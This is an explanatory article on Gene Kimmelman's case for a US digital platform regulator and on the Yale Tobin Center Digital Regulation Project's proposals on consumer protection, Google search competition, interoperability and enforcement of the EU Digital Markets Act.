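# Gene Kimmelman and the Yale Tobin Center's Digital Regulation Project

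## Kimmelman's case for a digital regulator before 2021

The Digital Regulation Project is a group of American, British and European economists and lawyers who write proposals for regulating dominant digital platforms, which connect groups such as buyers and sellers or readers and advertisers. Yale University's Tobin Center for Economic Policy hosts the group, which has published papers since May 2021. Gene Kimmelman, an American consumer advocate and former Justice Department official, co-wrote its later papers on the European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets rules in advance for the largest platforms. He had already argued publicly that antitrust law alone could not open these markets to competition, and that Congress should create a specialist regulator to work alongside it.

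Kimmelman began as a staff attorney at Public Citizen's Congress Watch, according to ProMarket's profile *Gene Kimmelman*. He ran the staff of the Senate Antitrust Subcommittee in the early 1990s, led public policy work at Consumer Reports for 14 years, and was chief counsel for competition policy in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division during Barack Obama's first term, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Gene Kimmelman*. In January 2014 he was named president of Public Knowledge, a Washington group that campaigns on technology and communications policy. Chris Lewis succeeded him in 2019, and Axios (2019) reported that Kimmelman would stay on to work on tech competition. He returned to the Justice Department as Deputy Associate Attorney General for the first 18 months of the Biden administration, and by March 2023 held fellowships at Yale's Tobin Center and at Harvard,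 according to the European Conference's *Gene Kimmelman* (2023). Harvard's Shorenstein Center on Media, Politics and Public Policy published his papers on a digital regulator in the years between his two Justice Department posts.

### How platform markets tip

A service has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. In his *Testimony of Gene Kimmelman* (2020), delivered to the Senate's antitrust subcommittee that March, Kimmelman described this effect on several groups: users want to be where other users are, sellers go where the buyers are, and advertisers bid on the exchange with the most publishers.

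This can end with one firm. Suppose a city has two apps for second-hand bicycles, one with 60 sellers and one with 40. Most buyers open only one app, so they choose the one with 60 sellers. Sales on the smaller app fall a little, and ten of its sellers switch to the larger one. The split is now 70 to 30, which gives the next buyer even more reason to choose the larger app. A few rounds later the split is 95 to 5, and the market has tipped. No one has cheated, but a newcomer would start with no bicycles listed, even if its app were better.

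Kimmelman argued that two other forces make the tipping worse. An extra search or sale costs a large platform almost nothing and provides data that improve its advertising, which a small rival cannot match. Consumers also "single-home", meaning they settle on one service and keep the default settings even when changing them would take seconds.

Self-preferencing means that a platform favours its own products over those of rivals that depend on it. For example, the leading bicycle app might start selling its own reconditioned bicycles and put them at the top of every search. Kimmelman acknowledged that shops do this all the time. When the pharmacy chain CVS gives its own acetaminophen a better shelf than Tylenol, the customer probably gets the same chemical for less. He treated the big platforms differently because they are dominant and their markets are prone to tip towards monopoly, which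 makes every remaining source of competition worth protecting. Firms that depend on the platform are one such source, because a company that does well in one line, such as maps or travel search, can expand into neighbouring lines until it offers a real alternative. If the platform can push that company far down its search results, it removes one of the few ways competition could return to a market that has tipped.

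Interoperability is the ability of separate services to work together. If the two bicycle apps had to carry each other's listings, the 60–40 split would no longer matter and buyers could choose the app they preferred. Kimmelman's real-world example was Facebook, which once let people on other social networks look up their Facebook friends with a click, then withdrew the feature from new competitors such as the video app Vine.

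The bicycle story also shows how antitrust enforcement differs from ex ante regulation. Antitrust enforcers act against a particular firm, usually after the fact, for unlawfully gaining or keeping market power. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US monopoly statute, forbids winning or keeping a monopoly by improper means but not simply having one, so there is no one to sue in the bicycle market. Ex ante regulation sets rules in advance for what certain firms must or must not do, and a regulator can apply them without first proving a violation.

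### An expert regulator beside antitrust

Kimmelman set out his position in *The Right Way to Regulate Digital Platforms*, a Shorenstein Center policy paper published in September 2019. His main complaint about antitrust was that enforcers can stop a violation and preserve existing competition but have no mandate to create more, and in a tipped market there is little left to preserve. He also thought the harm to users was difficult to measure. Most platforms charge users nothing, but he thought the competitive price might well be below zero, because users' data are worth enough to advertisers that a platform facing real rivals would pay for them. The overcharge would then be the payment users don't receive, which is hard to quantify in court.

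Kimmelman wanted Congress to give a regulator three powers. The regulator could order a dominant platform to interoperate with competitors and ban discrimination against businesses that rely on the platform to reach customers. It could also block mergers under a much stricter test than the antitrust agencies use. A platform that controlled a bottleneck would have to show that an acquisition of any size would expand competition.

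Kimmelman acknowledged that it would be hard to decide what counts as discrimination. He wrote that an app store pre-loaded on a phone may simply be part of the phone, whereas it looks like discrimination when Amazon favours its own grocery chain, Whole Foods, over another grocer on its marketplace. He offered no general test for telling the two apart, and took the difficulty as a reason to hand such questions to specialists who could settle disputes quickly.

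Kimmelman's closest precedent for a digital regulator was telephone regulation. In an article that the Benton Institute's *Gene Kimmelman* summarises, he said three decades of fights with telecoms, media and cable companies had taught him that strong antitrust worked only alongside equally strong market-opening rules. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required competing carriers to connect their networks, and Kimmelman presented this duty as a model for platforms. Yet a footnote to the 2019 paper concedes that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) made "fundamental errors" in carrying out the Act, that many small entrants went out of business, and that the competition Congress had hoped for largely failed to appear. Kimmelman concluded that the rules must be clear and dispute resolution fast. That is plausible, but the FCC's record is at least as good evidence that an expert agency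 can carry out such rules badly.

### The proposal for a Digital Platform Agency

Kimmelman published the fullest version of the plan in August 2020 with Tom Wheeler and Phil Verveer. Wheeler had chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, and Verveer had been the government's first lead counsel in the case that broke up AT&T, the telephone monopoly. *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions in the U.S.* (Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman, 2020) proposed a new federal body, the Digital Platform Agency.

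They began with how long antitrust cases take. In the AT&T case, more than nine years passed between the complaint and the break-up. The Microsoft case over web browsers ran from 1998 to 2002 on the narrowest count, or from 1990 to 2004 including the first investigation and the final approval of the settlement. It ended in conduct rules that most observers judged ineffective, and Google's Chrome later displaced all the browsers at issue.

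A second argument was that a new agency could make antitrust law itself more usable. Courts could in principle order a dominant firm to give rivals access to an essential facility, but judges dislike such orders because someone then has to supervise prices and terms day by day. Phillip Areeda, the scholar who did most to discredit these remedies, allowed an exception where a regulatory agency already existed to do the supervising. However, Kimmelman had warned in 2019 that regulation could also weaken antitrust claims in the same field after the Supreme Court's 2004 *Trinko* decision, which concerned the telephone rules. He therefore wanted the statute to state that it did not displace antitrust law.

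In 2019 Kimmelman preferred a new body but accepted that the regulator could sit within the FCC or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces both antitrust and consumer protection law. By August 2020 he and his co-authors had ruled this out. In *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions* they argued that old agencies carry precedents and habits from slower industries as "muscle memory". The FTC was also stretched thin, with duties that ran from mergers to robocalls and funeral homes, and Congress had a history of cutting its funding and jurisdiction when the agency tried to be proactive.

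The agency would have three commissioners, whom the president would appoint and the Senate confirm, for staggered five-year terms, with no more than two from one party. Its authority would rest on two duties from the common law, the body of rules that English and American judges built up case by case:

- The duty of care makes a provider responsible for anticipating and reducing the harm its business may cause. Courts once held railways to it when sparks from locomotives could set fire to barns along the track. For platforms it would mainly cover privacy and the security of personal data.
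- The duty to deal obliges whoever controls an essential service to offer it on equal terms, as a ferryman with the only boat on a river had to carry all comers. It would bind only "systemically important" platforms, a category the authors adapted from US banking law, which the agency would identify by looking at network effects, economies of scale, control of data and the like.

Under the duty to deal, the agency could require interoperability and restrict self-preferencing. The authors' favourite precedent was the FCC rule that lets people keep their phone number when they change carrier. They also quoted at length the economist Stanley Besen's warning that data sharing would be at least as complicated as connecting telephone networks, where companies only had to complete each other's calls and still fought over where to connect, at what quality and at what price. The proposal dropped Kimmelman's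 earlier idea that the agency could block mergers itself, and instead had it advise the antitrust authorities on them.

### How the codes would work

The most original part of the plan is the way it would make rules. A Code Council, half of it from industry and half representing the public, would draft codes of conduct for particular digital activities. The Council would have no regulatory power of its own. Wheeler and colleagues laid out the steps:

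1. The public or a company petitions for a code, or the Council or the agency proposes one, and the agency votes to open a consultation.
2. The Council gathers evidence and sends the agency a recommendation, with any minority reports, within six months.
3. The public has up to three months to comment.
4. The agency adopts, rejects or amends the draft line by line, and publishes its reasons.

A code approved by the agency would bind the companies concerned. The agency could use subpoenas to investigate violations, impose fines and issue injunctions. Anyone who claimed damage from a violation could complain to the agency or a federal court within three years. If the Council stalled or the commissioners preferred to act alone, the agency could write rules itself, normally taking at least six months.

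The paper pointed to industries that already work this way. Manufacturers and insurers began writing common fire-sprinkler standards in 1895, and governments now enforce many of the codes that followed. The electricity industry's reliability standards were voluntary until Congress made them mandatory after the 2003 blackout. Britain's Open Banking scheme is the closest match. When a voluntary effort failed, the competition authority ordered the nine largest banks to build common software connections through which customers could share their data with rival services. By mid-2020 another 90 banks were following the standards voluntarily, and just under 200 outside providers were authorised, though only 70 of them were operating. This is decent evidence that a regulator can get incumbents to build a shared interface. It is weaker evidence on whether customers then leave the incumbents, and the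 paper gave no figures on that.

### Objections and the authors' answers

A regulator that depends on industry for expertise may end up serving industry, a problem economists call capture, and a council with half its seats reserved for industry looks vulnerable to it. In *Key Elements and Functions of a New Digital Regulatory Agency*, a follow-up paper from February 2020, Kimmelman had answered the general worry by keeping the agency's powers narrow. Congress would list the tools the agency could use, and could forbid it to regulate prices or ownership. The August paper added the agency's right to overrule the Council or go around it. Both safeguards help only if the commissioners stay independent. The paper's example of supervised self-regulation, FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, is not wholly reassuring. The paper reported that government auditors had found the Securities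 and Exchange Commission's supervision of FINRA uneven. The plan also doesn't specify who would choose the Council's public members.

Critics on the other side feared heavy-handed regulation. Tom Lenard of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, attacked a similar British proposal as a risky experiment in utility-style regulation, which sets what water and power companies may charge. Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman largely agreed with him about utility regulation, and said their agency would target harmful outcomes and let companies decide how to avoid them. They objected more sharply to companies calling detailed rules too rigid and general principles too uncertain, because accepting both complaints would leave no regulation at all.

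The proposal is harder to defend on speed, which matters because the authors criticized antitrust as slow. Nine months of drafting and comment is much shorter than nine years of litigation, but the schedule sets no deadline for the agency's final review, and companies could challenge a finished code in court, as they can other federal rules. The remaining advantage is breadth, because a code binds every firm it covers, while a judgment binds only the parties to the case.

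The Brookings commentary *To regulate digital platforms, focus on specific business sectors* raised a different objection, that search, social media and online retail may have too little in common for one regulator of "platforms" to make sense. Codes for particular activities partly answer this. Public Knowledge's *Digital Regulator Proposal* (2024), published after Kimmelman had left the group, returned to the question of whether to use an existing agency. It argued that a larger FCC might blur the line between regulating networks and regulating content. It also argued that a new agency would probably cost less than retraining an old one, but gave no figures.

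### What became of the idea in Congress

Kimmelman's Public Knowledge colleague Harold Feld had also called for an agency in a book-length proposal, *The Case for the Digital Platform Act* (2019), which Kimmelman recommended to the senators in his testimony. When the August 2020 paper appeared, Axios' *Former government officials argue for a new tech agency* (2020) judged that the sitting Congress was unlikely to act, and that a later one would probably do so only if Democrats won both chambers and the presidency, which they did. A list of resources from Public Knowledge shows that a senator and Representative Peter Welch each introduced a bill for a digital regulator in May 2022, and that a bipartisan group of senators was still pressing for one in January 2024. Neither bill produced an agency. Public Knowledge was renewing its call for one in April 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's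 *Public Knowledge Pushes for Digital Platform Regulator* (2025), and Wheeler has since applied the code model to AI.

At Harvard in October 2022, Kimmelman predicted that the big platforms would have to follow the EU's Digital Markets Act outside the EU as well, because they "can't run two fundamentally different businesses" (Goldston and Lourenco, 2022, *Former DOJ Official Gene Kimmelman Talks Digital Market Regulation*).

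## The project's first papers, 2021 to 2023: consumer protection, search and interoperability

The Digital Regulation Project released its first two papers on 20 May 2021, one on consumer protection and one on internet search. Kimmelman had concentrated on who should regulate the platforms, while these papers were mostly about what a regulator should order them to do. Omidyar Network's *Leading economists lay out blueprint for regulators to protect online consumers* (2021) announced the launch. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, funded the work with the Knight Foundation and employed one of the authors, the lawyer David Dinielli.

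Dinielli co-wrote both papers, and a third on interoperability, with the economists Fiona Scott Morton of Yale, Gregory Crawford of Zurich, Paul Heidhues of Düsseldorf and Monika Schnitzer of Munich. Jacques Crémer of Toulouse and Amelia Fletcher of East Anglia also co-wrote the consumer protection and interoperability papers. Crémer had co-written a 2019 report on digital competition for the European Commission, and Fletcher one for the British government. Kimmelman, who was at the Justice Department when the project began, is not listed as an author on any of the three papers, but the search paper cites the agency plan he wrote with Wheeler and Verveer. The *Yale Journal on Regulation* published all three papers in a special issue in October 2023.

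Some of the authors had also advised companies in these markets. In the disclosures to *Equitable Interoperability* (Scott Morton, Crawford and colleagues, 2023), Scott Morton reported antitrust consulting for Apple and Amazon within the previous three years, and Crawford reported work for Apple. This is a reason to read the search paper with some care, because its proposed requirements apply to Google. However, the proposals in *Equitable Interoperability* would also force Apple to allow rival app stores on the iPhone.

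### Consumer protection as competition policy

In *Consumer Protection for Online Markets and Large Digital Platforms*, Crawford, Crémer and colleagues (2023) argued that competition, which economists usually count on to protect consumers, itself depends on consumer protection. A better product wins customers only if people pay attention to the market, find the relevant information, assess it and act on it. When people fail at any of these steps, sellers have less reason to offer a good deal. The losses can be large. The paper cites the economist Benjamin Handel, who found that employees in his American sample lost about $2,000 a year on average by not switching to a better health plan.

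Online firms can cause such failures through choice architecture, the way they present options to users. Suppose a film service charges $12 a month and takes one click to join but seven screens to cancel, while a rival offers the same films for $9. Subscribers who give up on cancelling overpay by $3 a month. The rival also loses customers it should have won, and the first service doesn't need to cut its price. At the launch Dinielli said that consumers who don't know what they're getting "won't switch to new or better products and services", so incumbents become stronger.

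Crawford and colleagues thought this had happened with Facebook. In their account, Facebook promised strong privacy while secretly building a tracking system, and competitors kept similar promises. The data helped Facebook gain users until the market began to tip, and Facebook then made people accept tracking. Part of this account comes from Scott Morton and Dinielli's own earlier work, so it isn't independent support. The account does show how deception could win users whom a company would normally have to attract with a better product.

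The paper lists eleven ways in which online markets differ from shops, in four groups:

- Buyers can't meet the seller or handle the goods, and advertising blends into other content.
- Firms can exploit habits and inattention, through automatically renewing subscriptions and the design of the page.
- Many services cost no money but collect data and attention, which they can use to manipulate or discriminate.
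- Platforms police the businesses and individuals who trade on them.

The largest platforms can also experiment on a scale that most businesses can't. In an A/B test, a firm shows two versions of a page to different groups of users and keeps whichever gets the result it wants. A large platform can compare thousands of versions on millions of users, far more than a supermarket could test by rearranging its shelves.

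Most of the proposed remedies are simple. Online sellers would have to give their contact details and the total price before purchase, accept returns and join a scheme for resolving disputes. Sites would have to label advertisements clearly, show all genuine reviews and stop offering rewards only for five-star ones. Selling fake reviews would be illegal. The largest advertising platforms would also have to test regularly whether users can tell advertisements from other content, and prove that users can. Normally the burden of proof would be on a regulator. Shifting it seems reasonable, because these companies already have the users and the tools for such tests.

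Crawford and colleagues acknowledged that giving people more information often fails. In one study they cited, only one or two in every 1,000 people shopping for software opened the licence agreement. Where buyers can't realistically protect themselves, they preferred minimum standards like those for food safety. Such standards also help new firms, since people are more willing to buy from an unknown seller when the law rules out the worst outcomes. They acknowledged that several of their remedies were already law in the EU. More ambitiously, they asked for regulators who understand A/B tests and algorithms well enough to catch a firm misusing them.

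### Why Google's lead in search lasts

In *More Competitive Search Through Regulation*, Heidhues, Bonatti and colleagues (2023) assumed that Google had a monopoly and that the antitrust allegations against it were broadly correct, and were more interested in why no competitor had caught up. They cited a lawsuit in which American states put Google's share of US searches at close to 90 percent, with no competitor above 7 percent.

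One advantage of a large search engine is that it has more clicks to learn from. Many people search for "hotels in Honolulu", so even a small engine soon gets enough clicks to rank those results well. Very few ask how many species of salamander exist, and only an engine with an enormous number of users gets such questions often enough to improve its results. People notice the better results and switch to the larger engine, which then improves even faster.

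Google also used contracts to keep rivals from getting the users they would need. Most people never change a default setting, and estimates in the paper put Google's payments to be the default search engine on Apple devices at between $8 billion and $15 billion a year. Google controls Android, so it didn't need to pay in the same way on Android phones. Manufacturers that wanted the Play Store had to install a bundle of Google apps, several of which led to Google Search. A manufacturer that sold phones with a competing version of Android risked losing the Play Store on all its phones.

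Banning these contracts may not be enough. After the European Commission ordered Google in 2018 to stop bundling its apps, the French search engine Qwant was reportedly close to becoming the default on some Huawei phones in Europe. Google then began charging manufacturers up to $40 a phone for its other apps, but offered a discount of roughly the same size if they kept Google's search engine and browser as defaults. Choosing Qwant for 10 million phones could therefore have cost a manufacturer $400 million.

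### Eleven ways to help a rival search engine

Five of the paper's proposals concern defaults. A regulator would stop a dominant search engine from buying exclusive default positions, stop Google from controlling a phone's home screen or requiring a bundle of its apps, and end the penalties for making competing versions of Android. It would also ban exclusive defaults on voice assistants and other connected devices, and consider requiring these devices to work with several search engines. A rival search engine could then bid for a place on some devices and gain the users it needs to improve.

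The remaining proposal about defaults is an alternative to policing the Android contracts. Google would hand Android and the Play Store to an independent non-profit, perhaps modelled on the Linux Foundation, which manages open-source software that competing companies help to write. Google could then no longer use the Play Store to secure placement for its search engine. But the separation would be expensive and would lose any benefit of developing Android and Google's apps together.

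Under two proposals, Google would license data to competitors on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. One covers its index of web pages, and the other covers its records of users' searches and clicks. The index covers hundreds of billions of pages, and a second one would contain much the same material, so Heidhues and colleagues saw little value in making every entrant build its own. The click records would help competitors answer questions such as those about salamanders.

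Later research casts some doubt on how much sharing search data would achieve. In a study described by ProMarket, a model predicts that giving Bing Google's search data would raise the chance of a user clicking Bing's top result from 23.5 to 24.8 percent, too little to change market shares much. The study has important caveats, and a newcomer might gain more than Bing, which already has its own index and many users. Still, the finding is a reason to give defaults more weight than data sharing.

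Two more proposals concern access to the results page. One would reserve at least half the space on the left of the first screen for results that no one had paid for and that weren't Google's own products. The other would bar Google from favouring its own services when ranking results. A travel site could then reach customers without buying an advertisement. The paper cites an investigation by the news site The Markup, which found that Google gave its own products and features 41 percent of the first page on laptops and 63 percent on phones.

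The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank critical of such rules, objects that direct answers may hurt rivals because users like them. This is a good objection to a fixed share, which applies to useful and self-serving answer boxes alike. Heidhues and colleagues offered 50 percent only as a starting point for regulators and design experts.

The last two proposals cover conduct more generally. Large search engines would report every acquisition in advance, so that a regulator could stop them from buying small companies that might become competitors. The regulator would also enforce standards on security, fraud and discrimination, which might make people more comfortable trying an unfamiliar search engine.

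Heidhues and colleagues thought real competition would require most of these measures together, because Europe's 2018 ban on exclusive defaults had barely changed the market. They may be right, but this requirement makes the programme difficult to test. If a regulator adopts two measures and the market barely changes, the diagnosis could be wrong, or the other nine measures could be missing.

METI, Japan's economy ministry, has a Japanese summary of the paper on its website, and Scott Morton sent the paper to Britain's competition authority in February 2025 for its investigation of Google's search business. In the United States, a bipartisan Senate bill would ban payments for default positions and require devices to offer a choice of search engines, according to ICLE, which opposes the bill in *The SEARCH Act Copies Europe's Homework—and Its Mistakes*.

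### Equitable interoperability

Two products can work together on terms that put one at a disadvantage. Anyone can copy the basic version of Android, for instance, but Google moved functions that other companies' apps need, such as push notifications, into its own software, so a phone without Google's apps works less well. Scott Morton and colleagues used "equitable interoperability" for a stricter standard, under which an entrant joins a platform "on qualitatively equal terms as others", including the platform's own competing services. Equal terms cover cost, speed, ease of use and usefulness, but they don't guarantee equal success.

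Suppose a social network has 90 users, a new one has 10, and users value each person they can reach at 10 cents a month. A new user can reach 90 people on the large network, worth $9 a month, or 10 on the small one, worth $1. To win that user, the small network has to offer $8 a month more value in some other way. Once the two networks connect, a user of either can reach all 100 people, and the $8 disadvantage disappears. The small network can then compete on privacy, price or how it moderates posts.

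Suppose the large network makes the connection slow and awkward, so that a contact on the other network is worth only 5 cents. Joining the large network is then worth $9.50, because it gives 90 contacts at the full 10 cents and 10 at 5 cents. Joining the small one is worth $5.50. The entrant is $4 behind again, although the networks are still interoperable. This is why the authors insisted on equal terms as well as a connection.

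They wanted a regulator to set this up in stages:

1. The regulator identifies a bottleneck, looking at the platform's size, its network effects and whether people can easily use several services at once.
2. A technical committee of companies, potential entrants, consumer representatives and neutral experts designs the interface. The regulator's staff could also do this themselves.
3. The regulator approves the interface if it helps competition, and licenses the firms that want to connect.
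4. The committee updates the interface, and the regulator can block changes that would shut rivals out.

The arrangement resembles the Code Council in Kimmelman's 2020 plan. Scott Morton and colleagues rejected leaving the job to industry alone. They cited research on mobile phone standards which found that companies steered a standards body towards technologies they had patented. They left open whether entrants should pay a fee to connect, but assumed in their examples that access would be free.

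Interoperability suits social networks because people join them mainly to reach one another. Apple's App Store is another candidate because licensed rival stores could compete on fees or on how carefully they select apps. The case is weaker for Amazon's marketplace, where sellers can already use tools such as Shopify to list their goods on several sites, and can pay Amazon to deliver orders placed elsewhere. A regulator would mainly have to keep those connections open and fair. In online advertising, Google represents both the advertiser and the publisher and also runs the auction between them. The authors thought that curing this conflict of interest might require a break-up.

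In *Neither interoperability nor data sharing will solve transnational monopoly*, a blog post from May 2021, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that few services beyond texts and email could ever be fully interoperable. Twitter and LinkedIn, for example, have different purposes and need to represent information differently. The project's proposal avoids some of this difficulty by covering only standard functions, such as text, images, video and calendars. A parent on another network could read that a school was closed but wouldn't see graphics that work only on Facebook. This also limits the remedy, because people may stay with the dominant network for the features that don't transfer.

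### Privacy, security and the incentive to invest

Connecting social networks can send a user's posts to a company the user never chose. Scott Morton and colleagues compared their system to the pneumatic tubes that once carried messages around office buildings, since messages would pass between companies without either being able to look through the other's records. Users would approve each friend on another network, and licences would restrict what companies did with incoming posts. They asked only that privacy be no worse than it would be without interoperability. Meeting that standard would still require someone to detect misuse of posts after they reached another company's computers.

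Licences are also their main answer to security concerns. Scott Morton and colleagues noted that in Britain's Open Banking scheme, outside developers must certify that they meet security requirements and join an approved list before they can receive customers' bank data. On the iPhone, Apple could continue to check each app for malware, and rival stores would be allowed to distribute only the apps Apple approved. This would protect users, but it would leave Apple deciding which apps they could install, so the regulator would have to supervise the checks as well.

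A common interface may also become outdated. A regulator that can block harmful changes can also delay useful ones, and the authors accepted that this could slow innovation. They suggested that the committee's recommendations take effect automatically after a set number of days unless the regulator rejected them. The telephone network is an encouraging precedent. After the FCC opened it to outside equipment, households could buy cordless phones and answering machines. But a telephone connection needs to change much less often than a social network does, so the precedent is not conclusive.

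On investment, ICLE's *Digital Competition Regulation* (2024) argues that rules of this kind stop large platforms from profiting fully from what they have built, and help challengers whether or not they are efficient. Scott Morton and colleagues had already argued that the largest platforms have too much market power for interoperability to put them out of business, and that monopolists innovate less than firms facing competition. Their first point is too weak, because a company can stay in business and still invest less. The search paper is more careful. It acknowledges that sharing Google's index would reduce Google's return from updating it, and says the licence fee should preserve the incentive to do so. The interoperability paper leaves fees to later research, so its answer is incomplete.

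By 2025 interoperability was part of the legal debate in several countries. PYMNTS's *Ex Ante Interoperability Regulation for Competitive Digital Markets* (2025) compares its place in EU, British and Australian reforms and calls it an effective remedy for platform dominance. Scott Morton and colleagues had been less certain that companies would obey. Discrimination can be hidden in an algorithm that few people understand, so they suggested paying employees who report it. They also warned that the profits at stake might be too large for any fine to deter a platform in time. If a company kept breaking the rules, they would let the regulator force it to sell part of its business. They presented interoperability as "light touch" regulation, but against a company determined to resist, it may work only if the regulator can credibly threaten a break-up.

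## Kimmelman's papers on the Digital Markets Act, 2022 to 2025

While the project published its first proposals, the European Union was turning several of the same ideas into law. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed the Digital Markets Act (DMA) in December 2020. EU lawmakers reached an informal agreement on 24 March 2022, and the law entered into force on 1 November, according to European Sources Online. Kimmelman left the Justice Department between those dates, then wrote two papers with members of the project and other European lawyers on how to make the DMA work.

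### Who the law covers and what it requires

The DMA applies to "core platform services" such as search engines, app stores, social networks and operating systems. Fletcher, Crémer and colleagues explain in *The Effective Use of Economics in the EU Digital Markets Act* (2024) that the Commission presumes a company is a gatekeeper if it passes two tests. It must have annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion. Its service must also have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU.

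In September 2023 the Commission designated Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, ByteDance (TikTok's parent), Meta and Microsoft as gatekeepers, covering 22 of their services. It left out Gmail, Outlook and Samsung's browser after their owners rebutted the presumption. The companies had until March 2024 to comply. The Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for a violation, or 20 percent for a repeat offense, and can order it to sell part of its business after repeated violations.

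Most of the duties come from antitrust cases, which Crémer, Dinielli and colleagues (2023), in *Enforcing the Digital Markets Act*, matched to the law's articles. These are some of the main ones:

| Duty | Earlier antitrust case |
|---|---|
| Don't combine users' data across services without consent | Facebook (Germany) |
| Let app developers tell customers about offers outside the app store | Apple App Store |
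| Don't use business users' data to compete against them | Amazon Marketplace |
| Let users remove apps and change default settings | Microsoft Explorer, Google Android |
| Don't favour your own products in rankings | Google Shopping |
| Give other companies' services the same access to a phone's functions as your own | Apple Pay |
| License search and click data to rival search engines | None listed |

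The project's search paper had also proposed the last of these duties.

### The law's two aims

The DMA is meant to make digital markets contestable and fair. The project's main paper on what those words mean is *Fairness and Contestability in the Digital Markets Act* (Crémer, Crawford and colleagues, 2023). Kimmelman did not co-write it.

In the early 1980s the economist William Baumol argued that even a monopolist would charge a competitive price if its market were contestable, meaning that a rival could enter, take its customers and leave again at no cost. Almost no market is like this, and internet search certainly is not. The fairness paper therefore drops Baumol's definition and calls a market contestable when smaller firms can overcome the barriers to entering and growing, to the benefit of users.

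Fairness means that users receive a just reward for what they contribute, and that businesses on a platform remain free to compete. Suppose a dating app earns €10 a month from each subscriber and can reach iPhone owners through only one app store. The store can raise its commission until the developer barely covers its costs, even though people buy the phone partly for its apps. A competing store would help. Where network effects make competition unrealistic, the paper allows for regulating quality or price. This goes further than Kimmelman did in 2020, when he suggested that Congress could bar a digital regulator from setting prices.

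The paper recommended that the law define both terms. The final text explains them in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation, but it describes fairness only in relation to business users. Some of the project's members consider this a flaw because it means the DMA can't deal with a platform that simply overcharges consumers.

### How to enforce it with too few people

*Enforcing the Digital Markets Act*, which Kimmelman wrote with eight others, starts from a shortage of staff at the European Commission. The Commission planned to assign 80 people to the law, while Andreas Schwab, who steered it through the European Parliament, wanted at least 150. Crémer and colleagues compared this with an estimate that 1,195 people work on EU telecoms rules across the Commission, an EU-level body and the national regulators. Telecoms regulators supervise many more companies, so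 the comparison probably overstates the gap.

With so few people, the Commission has to choose its cases. The paper suggests a rough calculation:

*net benefit = (probability of finding a violation × benefit of finding it) − cost of the case*

The benefit includes deterring other companies and learning how a service works. The authors also wanted a few investigations that the calculation wouldn't favour, so that companies couldn't predict which violations would go uninvestigated.

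Gatekeepers must report each year on how they comply, and Kimmelman and his co-authors wanted these reports to include evidence that the Commission could check. For example, a search company's description of the A/B tests it ran for self-preferencing, with the results, would be far more useful than a statement that its ranking algorithm has no data on who sells each product. From the second year, reports should also show what had changed, including how many users switched services, how many new businesses entered and how fees moved. A public summary in plain language would help small companies use their new rights and point out false claims.

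This calculation can lead a regulator to investigate companies that write clear reports and leave alone those that write vague ones. Suppose a clear report suggests a 50 percent chance of a violation worth €100 million to stop, and a case would cost €10 million. The expected net benefit is €40 million. Another company's vague report suggests a 60 percent chance of a similar violation, but untangling it would cost €30 million, so the expected net benefit is €30 million. A regulator that followed the calculation would investigate the company with the clear report, and that company would write a vague one the next year. Crémer and colleagues therefore told the Commission to investigate companies with vague reports even when this costs more. This is good advice, but it is hard to follow for an agency that is short of staff and needs early successes.

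They wanted the Commission to give specialists on each gatekeeper a key, perhaps leading, role in investigations, alongside specialists on each type of service. Someone who knows Apple's business well is more likely to notice when Apple renames a function to avoid an obligation. That person may also grow too close to Apple, so the authors suggested rotating staff.

National competition authorities can help with investigations, and some have dealt with the same companies for years. But a national case ends if the Commission opens DMA proceedings on the same matter, and the Commission tends to get the credit. The paper suggested giving national authorities more prominent credit for their work and borrowing from the joint teams that the European Central Bank and national supervisors use to oversee large banks. Private parties could take simpler disputes to national courts.

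### Keeping antitrust in reserve

The DMA did not replace EU antitrust law, and several cases against gatekeepers were still open when it passed. Where the DMA covered all the conduct in a case, Crémer and colleagues usually preferred a settlement in which the company promised to do what the DMA would soon require anyway. Users would benefit earlier, and the company would avoid a finding of guilt that others could use to claim damages. If the company stalled, the Commission could continue the antitrust case and apply both laws. The EU's top court had allowed such parallel proceedings in a 2022 postal case, provided the two laws had different aims and the authorities coordinated.

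Their clearest example was the iPhone's contactless payment chip, which Apple had reserved for Apple Pay. In July 2024 the Commission closed its case over the chip after Apple committed to opening it to rivals, much as the paper had suggested.

Online advertising was harder for the DMA to address. According to allegations the paper cites, Google placed its own bidding computers close to its auction machines and set deadlines so short that rivals' bids often arrived late. The authors found nothing in the DMA that banned this kind of discrimination, so they expected antitrust law to remain necessary and thought a break-up might be needed too. In September 2025 the Commission used antitrust law to fine Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own advertising services.

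### What the law leaves out

In an ordinary antitrust case, an authority has to define the market and show that the company dominates it and that its conduct harms competition. The company may reply that the conduct also makes its service more efficient. Under the DMA, once the Commission has designated a service, it only has to show that the company broke a rule, and the company cannot use efficiency as a defence.

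Fletcher and colleagues, again including Kimmelman, defended this choice although most of them are economists. They cited a finding that the median EU case over abuse of dominance, excluding settlements, took four years between 1990 and 2005 and 7.4 years from 2015. Large companies can keep paying for economic studies that the authority must then answer. When an authority wins, the decision may depend so heavily on one company's facts that other companies see no reason to change. Some harms, such as the loss of a rival that never got started, are almost impossible to prove. Antitrust law also offers no remedy when a market tips without any violation, as with the bicycle apps.

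A fixed rule also prohibits some harmless conduct. The authors accepted more of these mistakes because they thought the existing system too often failed to stop real harm. They offered strong evidence about delay, but much less about how often the new rules would block something useful.

Hanspach and Kuyterink (2022), in *You Can (Try to) Keep the Economists Out of the DMA*, predicted that the law's vague terms would bring economic disputes back anyway. Fletcher and colleagues partly agreed. Suppose Amazon ranks products by speed of delivery, which favours sellers who use Amazon's own delivery service. If shoppers would pay €1 to get a parcel a day earlier, but the ranking treats a day as worth €3, the extra €2 looks like self-preferencing. Economists can estimate how much shoppers would pay. They can also help decide whether a milder measure would open the market just as well. If it would,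 the gatekeeper may choose it.

The authors wanted economists to work mostly on general guidance and on testing remedies. They warned that people would probably judge the law a failure if companies answered every question with thousands of pages of their own analysis.

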